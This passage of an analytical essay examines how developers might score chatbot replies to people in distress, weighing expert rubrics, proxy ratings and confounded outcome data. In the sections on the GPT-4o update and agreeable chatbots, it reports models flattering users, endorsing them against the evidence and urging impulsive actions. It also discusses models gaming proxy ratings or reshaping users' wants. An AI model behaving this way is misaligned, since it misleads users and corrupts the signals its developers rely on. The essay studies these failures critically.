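| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
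| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Models of the judges did no better overall than random weights, and worse than equal weights. Their advantage over the judges therefore came from applying a rule consistently, not from any skill in weighing the evidence.

Fitting the weights to outcomes helped a great deal with the 861 patients, but not with the grades of 90 students, where there were ten predictors and so only nine students per predictor. The committee's figure of 0.19 is uncertain because Dawes could compare the committee's ratings with later results for only 23 students.

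Weights matter so little because formulas that count the same things in the same direction tend to produce similar rankings. Suppose a rubric has three unrelated criteria, each with a correlation of 0.3 with a good outcome. With equal weights, the total score has a correlation of 0.52 with the outcome. Doubling the weight of one criterion lowers this only to 0.49. But if the writers mistakenly deduct points for one criterion that helps, the correlation drops to 0.17.

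Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded predicted survival.

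### Scoring by rule when nobody has the outcomes

A developer can use equal weights or a model of its experts without knowing what happened to any user. Dawes recommends equal weights when outcomes are unavailable. For example, an admissions committee might want students who will flourish in their profession, but it has no precise measure of that and would have to wait some 20 years to apply one. It can still add up test scores, grades and references. Similarly, clinicians could list what a good reply to a distressed user contains, and a developer could count how many of those items each reply includes. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, automated judges typically weight criteria equally.

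But researchers could only show that these methods work by checking them against known outcomes. Goldberg acknowledges that the method was meant for situations without outcomes, but that testing it required a task where the diagnoses were known. Goldberg assumed that the result would carry over, which is reasonable if the experts' general policy is at least roughly right. In Goldberg's study, even the least accurate psychologist had a correlation of 0.14 with the diagnoses. No one has a comparable figure for clinicians choosing between replies. If their policy had no relation to what helps users, G would be zero and so would the model's accuracy. If they favoured the more harmful reply, the model would favour it more consistently than they did.

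Einhorn's study of pathologists shows the limits of consistency. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, which include this study, models of the pathologists' judgments did no better than the pathologists themselves, because making a rating more consistent doesn't help if the rating has no predictive value. The features the pathologists rated became useful only when a formula weighted them using the patients' survival times.

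Equal weights have a similar weakness, because Dawes fixed the direction of every predictor in advance. Most people can guess that good grades are a good sign, but the advocates of reply A and reply B disagree about whether giving the crisis number first should earn or lose points. A developer who chose the wrong direction would have the backwards criterion in the example above.

Another objection is that adding up item scores can miss what makes a reply good as a whole. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that scoring item by item did not consistently bring automated judges closer to human judgments than one overall score did, and in one set of tests moved them much further away. This is a serious problem if the aim is to reproduce people's preferences, but less clearly one if the aim is to help users, since the pathologists'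 overall verdicts were the wrong thing to reproduce. Only outcomes could show whether the same is true of people's overall judgments of replies in a crisis conversation.

### Conversation as data for a formula

Meehl left open-ended questions to clinicians, and talking to someone in distress is open-ended too. Crisis counsellors have a clear goal, to help the person become calmer, but *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) calls their task "inevitably open-ended" because they have so much freedom in how to pursue it. When Meehl was writing, a formula could use such conversations only if someone coded them by hand.

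Language models can now do much of that coding. Chen (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, used them to score therapists' empathy and other qualities in about 2,000 hours of transcripts, after checking the scores against human ones. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested features that a language model had extracted from text on three prediction tasks, including whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful. In all three tasks, the most influential feature was one that the language model had extracted.

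The coding is less reliable for open conversations, the kind that chatbots have with users. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), language models scored psychiatric symptoms from semi-structured interviews about as consistently as human raters, but they did worse on open conversations, where they underestimated the symptoms' severity.

A language model could also predict the outcome directly, without a formula. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four fairly small models estimated people's life satisfaction from survey answers in 64 countries, and ordinary regression was more accurate. This fits Dawes's division of labour, with the language model taking the expert's role of noticing things and a formula adding them up. Stronger models may not need the formula. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best model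 ranked new ventures more accurately by itself than when the researchers combined its forecasts with those of the best human expert. However, the study didn't test a fitted formula, so it doesn't show whether the model would have been more accurate than one.

Open-ended conversation therefore meets more of the conditions for formulas than it once did. The facts can be put into a form that a machine can process, and the outcome can be as simple as whether the user had a crisis within 30 days. The number of possible replies is still unlimited, but a language model can draft several and a formula can score each on features such as whether it asks directly about suicide. Replies with the same features get the same score, so if a rubric records only whether a reply asks about suicide and whether it gives a crisis line number, the score doesn't reflect which came first.

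The condition that the future must resemble the past is harder to meet. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while medical risk scores can stay the same for decades. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because developers use the score to change the replies, whereas a parole table doesn't change the men it describes. If sympathetic replies have tended to precede good outcomes, a model trained on that pattern may put a sympathetic phrase in every reply, including those where it does no good.

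Training may also make the choice of weights more important. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), weighting a rubric's criteria by importance rather than equally improved its accuracy in choosing between pairs of replies by at most about 6 percent. When the researchers trained a small model on the scores, its win rate on a general test rose by 41 percent with the importance weights and 14 percent with equal weights. Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter comes from ranking people who did not change in response to the formula, so it may not hold for a model that learns to produce whatever scores well.

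## Choosing the outcome: proxies and delayed effects

A developer who wants to fit a standard to outcomes first has to decide which outcome to record. In the example of the late-night message about not seeing the point, the model sends either reply A, the crisis number, or reply B, the direct question. The developer could then record whether the user gave a thumbs-up, came back, felt better an hour later, contacted a service, or had a crisis within 30 days. All of these are observed outcomes, and they could favour different replies.

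If the aim is to prevent crises, only the last one measures it directly. The others are proxies.

| What the company records | Cost | Delay | Closeness to what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Almost nothing | Seconds | Whether the user liked the reply |
| Return visits | Almost nothing | Days or weeks | Whether the user wants the chatbot, because it helps or because they depend on it |
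| Mood an hour later | A short questionnaire | An hour | Whether the user felt some relief, which may not last |
| Contact with a service | Asking the user, or sharing data with the service | Hours to weeks | Whether the user took a step towards help |
| Crisis within 30 days | Following users up, or access to health records | A month | The aim itself, apart from crises that nobody records |

A user who was complaining about a job would probably give reply A a thumbs-down. A suicidal user might dislike reply B but still be safer because they were asked. Return visits are just as ambiguous, since a user who stays away may have recovered, found a counsellor or died.

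Waiting longer to measure outcomes doesn't help if the company still measures use. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, draw this lesson from recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms. Developers first optimised these systems for clicks, views and likes. When they saw that these measures often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to long-term value, but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform. The change often failed to reduce problems such as addiction, and sometimes made them worse.

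Questionnaires measure how people are doing more directly. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists established ones for loneliness, dependence and well-being, among other things. But people drop out of studies that question them repeatedly, and they may talk differently if they know researchers are reading their conversations. A language model could cheaply estimate a person's score from what they write instead, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that researchers would have to validate such estimates.

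Training a chatbot takes a great many scores, which are slow and expensive to get from records of crises. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use cheap, quick measures instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fuller account of what happened when it gave thumbs-up ratings a larger part in training GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

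OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

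OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version with those from other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. In-house experts also spend time talking with each new model, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off or worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. None of the tests required for release measured it.

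OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions. It relied on the metrics and released the update on April 24 and 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, staff monitoring early use had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

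OpenAI said that the release was "the wrong call" and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

The episode shows that a short-term proxy can mislead a company. OpenAI does not report measuring what happened to people after their conversations, so the episode is not evidence against measuring outcomes in general. A rating records what someone thinks of a reply, and people can like a reply that makes them angrier or more impulsive. The testers caught part of what the ratings missed, though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, so their success is weak evidence about whether clinicians can predict how a reply will affect a user. The company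 was also persuaded only after observing real use for two days.

The ratings' contribution is uncertain because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its account also leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A company could count how often its testers' warnings prove right, as Meehl proposed doing for cases where clinicians overrule a formula.

### When people prefer the worse advice

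Experiments have since shown that people can give higher ratings to advice that has a worse effect on them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 language models with people. The models endorsed what a user had done or wanted to do 49 percent more often than humans did. They also took the writer's side in 51 percent of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

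The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a reply or chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

| Effect of endorsing the person's behaviour | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
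|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

People still rated the agreeable replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more inclined to come back for advice. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would probably have picked the agreeable one.

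Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. A warm, human-like style did not change this effect either. The problem was therefore what the replies endorsed, and a developer could not fix it by making the replies sound more neutral.

These outcomes are proxies too. Cheng and colleagues asked people straight away how willing they were to apologise, but did not measure whether their relationships improved. Nobody else had judged the participants' own conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot actively disapproved of people's behaviour, and there was no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from being criticised. The experiments are still good evidence that ratings miss something, because the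 ratings and the willingness to make amends came from the same people and moved in opposite directions.

### The arithmetic of choosing by a proxy

A weak proxy can still be useful, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best ratings. If the ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the versions differ. If the correlation between ratings and true benefit is r, and both are normally distributed, then:

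expected true gain = r × gain on the proxy

The table gives the results in standard deviations for two invented correlations.

| Versions compared | Gain on the proxy | True gain if r = 0.6 | True gain if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Choosing among ten versions with the better measure improves the outcome more than choosing among 10,000 with the weaker one. A company might therefore help users more by testing a few versions and following users for a month than by collecting ratings on thousands of versions. This depends on the real correlations between the measures and the outcome, which nobody knows for replies to people in distress. The proxy also overstates the improvement more as a company compares more versions. At a correlation of 0.2, the gap between the apparent and the true gain grows from 1.2 standard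 deviations with ten versions to 3.1 with 10,000.

In this simple case, the true gain has the same sign as r, which is negative when the replies people like best tend to be the ones that harm them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats a proxy as the true benefit plus an error, and proves that raising the proxy also raises the benefit if the benefit and error are normally distributed and the benefit varies more. This holds even if the two are negatively correlated, because an error that varies less than the benefit can't outweigh it.

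The gain can also be negative when r is positive, if the proxy is occasionally very wrong. Suppose ratings and benefit have a correlation of 0.5 among 99 of the 100 versions. The last version flatters people, and its ratings are 4 standard deviations above the mean, but it leaves people 1 standard deviation worse off than the average version. The correlation across all 100 is still about 0.4, which looks reassuring. A developer who compared ten randomly chosen versions would usually miss the flattering one and gain about 0.6 on average, while one who compared all 100 would almost certainly choose it and lose 1.

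A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as a proxy's error becomes more heavy-tailed relative to the true benefit, optimising the proxy goes from useful to useless to harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates that, with heavy-tailed errors, safely selecting the top 1 percent can require a correlation between the proxy and the true benefit as high as 0.99995, which no measure of a conversation will come close to.

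A developer can't rule out such errors by looking at past replies, because training changes the replies and the extreme case may appear only after the developer starts rewarding the proxy.

### Two proxies that failed in medicine

Medicine has tested many proxies against the results they stand for. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. Doctors expected that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and the drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, and randomly assigned each to stay on a drug or take a placebo.

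After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. If they had recorded only heartbeats, they would have concluded that the drugs were a success.

The extra beats did predict death, but reducing them didn't prevent it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which is about cancer trials, reports that a marker often tracks how individual patients fare but much less often tracks whether a treatment helps them. For example, the treatment may affect survival in a way the marker doesn't capture, as the heart drugs must have done. Mood an hour later could fail as a proxy in the same way. Users who feel better may well have fewer crises, but a chatbot that cheered them up by changing the subject could also put them off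 asking for help. To know whether replies that improve mood also prevent crises, a developer would need to compare several kinds of reply and record both mood and crises.

Even a result based on deaths applies only to certain people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, accepts CAST's warning for patients like those in the trial but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with different heart conditions.

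Another proxy failed because its relationship to the outcome differed between groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial formula that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. The formula predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for how ill they would be. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

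Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients against their medical records. The formula predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above that score. They calculated that if equally ill patients had been treated equally, the figure would have been 46.5 percent.

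Measuring whether users contact a service could mislead a chatbot developer for the same reason. Few users who have no counsellor nearby or can't afford one will make contact, however good the reply was. The company might conclude that suggesting a counsellor doesn't work for people like them and train the chatbot to stop. Hospital records of crises have a similar gap, because people who avoid hospitals will seem to be doing well.

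The failure was fairly easy to fix once someone had found it. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer switched to an outcome that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic illnesses. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86 percent. They still fitted a formula to outcomes and changed only which outcome they used.

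### Optimising for long-term well-being

Several researchers now want developers to replace short-term ratings with measures of how people fare over time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and could pick a role for the chatbot, such as a "coach" that challenges them. Short-term ratings would remain a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

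Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. The chatbot answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is fine on its own, but over several weeks they may keep the user from facing the truth. A standard that scores replies one at a time can't detect this, whether the standard comes from experts or from users' ratings.

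Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. This is essentially an expert rubric, and the researchers acknowledge that it would have to be checked against outcomes. The second uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. These predictions are also a proxy, so training hard on them could reward replies that score well without improving outcomes. Only the third uses observed long-term outcomes directly, by following people up and favouring the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

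Critics could object that follow-up data would be noisy and that collecting it would invade privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. Several randomised trials have tracked chatbot users' well-being for weeks, which shows that some follow-up is feasible.

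The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Someone who asks for comfort and is challenged instead may reasonably want to know who decided this was good for them. Denton and colleagues share the aim of long-term well-being but point out that people and cultures disagree about what that means. They want developers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

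Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons when the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch the mode off. They concede that this wouldn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people. The reply works well for someone who has asked for a coach, but less well for someone who writes late at night that they don't see the point, because that person may never have chosen a mode and the company has to have a default. A default trained on ratings wouldn't be neutral, since it also shapes how people think and act, as the experiments on agreeable chatbots show.

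Asking users later whether they were glad of a reply would reduce the paternalism, because they would judge for themselves what was good for them. A user who resented being asked about suicide might feel differently a week later. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that long use of a chatbot can gradually change people's opinions and goals, so a model could earn good later ratings by changing what users want. The users worst served by a reply may also be the least likely to answer. And someone may be glad of a reply without knowing that it misled them, so a favourable later judgment does not measure values such as honesty.

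## Confounding: why recorded outcomes can mislead

A developer who records the right outcome can still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the developer follows users for 30 days after the late-night message, counts their crises accurately, and finds more crises after reply A (the crisis number) than after reply B (the direct question). Reply A may have caused the extra crises, but the model may also have given reply A mostly to people who were already in more danger. In that case the comparison is confounded, because the user's risk influenced both which reply the user received and what happened next.

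### The effect of a reply

The effect of a reply on a user is the difference between what happens if the user receives it and what would have happened if the same user had received the alternative at that moment:

effect of A rather than B = outcome after A − outcome after B

If a crisis counts as 1 and no crisis as 0, the effect of reply A is −1 for a user whose crisis it prevents and 0 for a user who would have stayed well with either reply. The log contains each user's outcome under only one reply, because the model sent only one. When a user receives reply A and stays well, nobody can tell whether the effect was −1 or 0. Closer follow-up doesn't help, since the outcome under the other reply never happened.

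Researchers estimate an average effect by comparing people who received reply A with people who received reply B. This works only if the two groups would have fared equally well after the same reply.

Developers also have to specify which change's effect they want to estimate. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of one message, with the earlier conversation held fixed, from the effect of a feature such as incivility and from the effect of repeated exposure to that feature. A developer needs the effect of a message to choose between two replies at one point in a conversation, and the effect of a feature to decide how many points a rubric should give for asking directly.

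### A helpful reply that looks harmful

In this invented example, the model had 10,000 conversations, 2,000 of them with high-risk users. It gave reply A to 80 percent of those users and 10 percent of the others.

| Users | Received A | Crises after A | Received B | Crises after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 400 | 50 (12.5%) |
| Everyone else | 800 | 8 (1%) | 7,200 | 90 (1.25%) |
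| All | 2,400 | 168 (7.0%) | 7,600 | 140 (1.8%) |

Reply A reduces crises by a fifth in both groups. Yet the overall crisis rate is 7.0 percent after reply A and 1.8 percent after reply B, so reply A looks nearly four times worse. This is because two-thirds of the people who received reply A were at high risk, compared with about one in 19 of those who received reply B.

A fair comparison applies each reply's rates to the whole population, of which 20 percent is at high risk:

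crisis rate if everyone received A = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

crisis rate if everyone received B = 0.2 × 12.5% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3.5%

The model's current mix of replies leads to 308 crises. A developer who used the raw outcomes as labels would train the model to stop giving reply A, and the number of crises would rise to 350. Giving everyone reply A would instead have lowered it to 280.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, split such a raw difference into two parts:

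raw difference = effect on the people who received A + selection bias

The 2,400 people who received reply A would have had a crisis rate of 8.75 percent if they had received reply B, so reply A's effect on them was −1.75 percentage points. The people who actually received reply B had a crisis rate of 1.84 percent. The 6.91-point gap between those two rates is selection bias, and adding it to the effect of −1.75 points gives the raw difference of 5.16 points. With ten million conversations, the raw difference would be the same but look more certain, because selection bias doesn't shrink as the log grows.

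### Asthma and pneumonia

Confounding can also make something dangerous look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One system produced readable rules, including that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

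The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made these patients safe.

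The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that error, but they didn't know what other errors the networks contained, so they chose a simpler, less accurate model. Testing the networks on more patients would not have revealed this error, because the new patients with asthma would also have received intensive care.

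Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. It was more accurate than the other methods they compared and contained the same asthma pattern. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

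### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and bail is the standard example. Under New York law, judges may consider only whether a defendant would return to court. In the records that Kleinberg and colleagues used for *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and 15 percent of those missed a court date. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have missed one. If judges jailed people who seemed evasive in person, those people were riskier than released defendants with the same written record. A formula fitted to the released defendants would then underestimate the risk of those who were jailed.

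Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the way courts assign cases. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the formula had been used to choose some of those released defendants to jail. This doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the records show what each released person did, and a jailed person cannot miss court.

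Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6 percent of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Using the formula to choose the same number of extra defendants to jail would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1 percent. This comparison assumes that the lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting risks missing from the record, an assumption the researchers also examined.

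According to the bail study, earlier research comparing formulas with professionals largely ignored selective labels. A study of hiring, for instance, may include only the applicants whom the company hired. If managers had already turned away the worst candidates, they would get no credit for it. This weakens some of the older evidence, though the bail study suggests that a formula can still outperform professionals when researchers account for the problem.

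The people missing from a chatbot's outcome data are mostly users who leave. Zhang and colleagues studied Crisis Text Line, where 29 percent of conversations received a rating and 87 percent of those ratings were positive. The share of all conversations that helped could therefore be anywhere from 25 percent, if everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, to 96 percent, if they were all satisfied. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that a model could predict fairly well which exchanges users would rate (an AUC of 0.71), so the rated exchanges were not a random sample.

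Recorded outcomes are especially misleading when the reply affects which users leave. Suppose 1,000 users receive each reply and 50 in each group later have a crisis. If reply A drives away 30 of those 50 and reply B drives away 10, a company that has data only on users who stay will count 20 crises after reply A and 40 after reply B. It would conclude that reply A halves the number of crises, when reply A only drove away more of the users who later had one.

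### Adjusting for differences between users

The calculation that gave 2.8 and 3.5 percent is called adjustment. The developer sorts users into groups with similar risk, compares the replies within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. Adjustment assumes that, within a group, nothing else influences both the reply and the outcome.

Chat logs can record confounders more completely than hospital records do. A doctor may react to a patient's pallor without writing it down, but a model's reply depends only on its input and on chance. A company that saves the entire input, including the model's instructions and any stored information about the user, therefore has a record of everything that influenced the reply apart from chance.

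Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, note that each user's context and message are effectively unique. The developer therefore has to summarise conversations to group them, and the summary may leave out something that affected the model's response.

Suppose the company's risk flag marks only half of the high-risk users in the example, while the model detects the rest from their wording. The flagged group still gives the correct rates of 10 percent after reply A and 12.5 percent after reply B. But the unflagged group mixes 1,000 high-risk users with 8,000 others, and its rates are 5.5 percent after reply A and about 1.6 percent after reply B. The adjusted rates for the whole population are about 6.0 and 2.6 percent, so even after the developer adjusts for risk, reply A looks more than twice as harmful as reply B when it is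 actually less harmful.

Replies also differ in many ways at once. If replies that give the crisis number tend to be shorter and cooler in tone, a developer who compares them with other replies may attribute the effect of the tone to the number. Athey and colleagues add that a feature's effect can depend on the reply's other features. For example, an empathetic reply might annoy users if it also contained a list of facts.

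### Weighting by the chance of each reply

Instead of grouping users, the developer can work out how likely the model was to send the reply that each user received, and count the user in inverse proportion. A high-risk user had an 80 percent chance of reply A, so each one who received it counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 users. The others had a 10 percent chance, so each of those counts as ten. This gives the same answers as adjustment:

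rate for A = (160 ÷ 0.8 + 8 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 10,000 = 2.8%

rate for B = (50 ÷ 0.2 + 90 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 10,000 = 3.5%

The method assumes that the developer has the right probabilities and that every kind of user had some chance of getting each reply. A language model can often supply the probability of the text it wrote, which a doctor could not do for a treatment decision, but the probability of any exact wording is tiny. The health coaching study therefore reduced each reply to a choice of tool and a choice of style, and estimated the probability of each choice. This makes the weights manageable, but it treats replies with the same tool and style as interchangeable. The study also makes no claim about long-term effects.

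Small probabilities can make the estimate unreliable even when they are correct. If the model gave reply A to only 8 of the 8,000 lower-risk users, each would count as 1,000 people. One crisis among the eight would add ten percentage points to the estimated rate for reply A, while no crises would make the reply look perfectly safe for this group. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the variance of such an estimate grows with the average squared weight, so a few large weights can account for most of it. In a simulation in *OTROPE* (2026), weighting performed poorly once the old and new replies barely overlapped. Developers are likely to face this problem because a new standard often calls for replies that the old model rarely gave.

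If the model never gives a particular reply to some users, their records contain nothing about that reply's effect on them. A company that already requires the model to give the crisis number to anyone who mentions a suicide plan has no cases in which such a person received only the direct question. Dropping these users from the analysis makes the estimate more stable, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that the estimate then applies to a different population. In this example, it would no longer cover the users the company was most worried about.

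De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling some of these gaps with decisions on which experts agree. This is reasonable where the experts have good grounds for agreeing. The method can't settle whether reply A helps people with a plan, because using it would mean assuming that the experts who require reply A are right.

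### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the user's risk affects which treatment the user gets. The assignment of bail cases to judges is one example. Crisis Text Line is another, because counsellors choose their shifts but the service assigns conversations at random within a shift.

Zhang and colleagues used this to check which habits of counsellors improve conversations. They compared counsellors on the same shift, since different kinds of people write in at different times. They also measured each counsellor's habits in half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half, because within a single conversation a counsellor's words could simply reflect how it was going. For example, counsellors say "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, but saying it more often would not make conversations go better.

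Several apparent effects shrank or disappeared. Conversations in which counsellors used more positive language had better outcomes, but mostly because of the circumstances; people who are easier to help may invite a more cheerful tone. Longer conversations were more likely to reach a proper close, largely because conversations end early when the person stops replying. Writing longer messages and echoing the person's words still seemed like promising ways to improve ratings. A model that used such habits to predict which of two counsellors on a shift would get better ratings was right 56.6 percent of the time. For proper closes, it was right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

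Chatbots constantly produce natural experiments, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Athey and colleagues call these "micro experiments". In a simple version of their method, the developer runs the model a second time on the same input and stores the reply that the user did not see. The developer then keeps only the conversations in which one reply was A and the other was B. Chance decided which reply each user saw, so the users who saw A and those who saw B should have the same mixture of risks, whether or not anyone recorded those risks.

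In the invented example, this would leave about 640 high-risk conversations and 1,440 others. Half of each group would have received reply A, giving 1,040 people per reply. The expected crisis rates are 3.8 percent after reply A and 4.7 percent after reply B. This comparison correctly favours reply A, and the developer doesn't need to know who was at high risk to make it. The rates differ from 2.8 and 3.5 percent because the method leaves out conversations where both replies were the same. With only about 39 crises after reply A and 49 after reply B, chance variation could easily hide a real difference of this size, so a developer would need many more conversations.

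The stored reply must come from the same model version, with the same instructions and settings, as the reply the user saw. The result also applies to reply A as the model writes it, including any cool tone that comes with the crisis number. That is useful to a company deciding whether to make the model give the number more often, but less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the number itself helps. If the model always gives reply A to people who mention a plan, running it again will only produce reply A.

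A change in the model's instructions can also serve as a natural experiment. If a new instruction makes reply A more common, the developer can compare users before and after the change, or users who received different versions. This assumes that the instruction affects users only by making reply A more common, and that nothing else changed at the same time. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have violated the second assumption, since OpenAI changed several things at once.

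Ratings can mislead when users choose their own model. For example, readers who like concise prose may choose a concise model and rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with running the models again on saved inputs, is enough to compare the models fairly in such cases. The fairness comes from the experiment, though the logs can make the estimate more precise. The paper limits its method to single exchanges, because in longer conversations each reply affects what the user writes next, which affects later replies.

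*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that simulated users don't remove confounding, even though a developer can give the same simulated person both replies. A language model playing a user fills in traits that the developer left unspecified, and the reply can influence which traits it fills in. In the text the model learned from, people who receive crisis numbers are often suicidal, so it may play a more suicidal person after reply A. The developer can check for this by asking simulated users about something the reply could not have changed, such as past suicide attempts. If they report more attempts after reply A than after reply B, the two replies in effect went to different people.

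### Experts learn from confounded experience too

Confounding affects expert judgment too, because clinicians learn partly from what happens to the people they treat. A clinician who gives the crisis number mainly to patients in danger will see many of them go on to have a crisis, and may come to distrust the number because they can't see how those patients would have fared without it. A developer with records can at least sort users by risk and correct 7.0 and 1.8 percent to 2.8 and 3.5 percent, but few clinicians keep the records they would need to do this.

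Experts often know why people received different treatment, which can't be inferred from outcomes alone. Anyone who knew that hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care could see what was wrong with the pneumonia rule. Similarly, a clinician who read a sample of conversations might notice that the model gave reply A mostly to people who sounded hopeless. The developer could then record hopelessness and adjust for it, even if the clinician didn't know which reply worked better.

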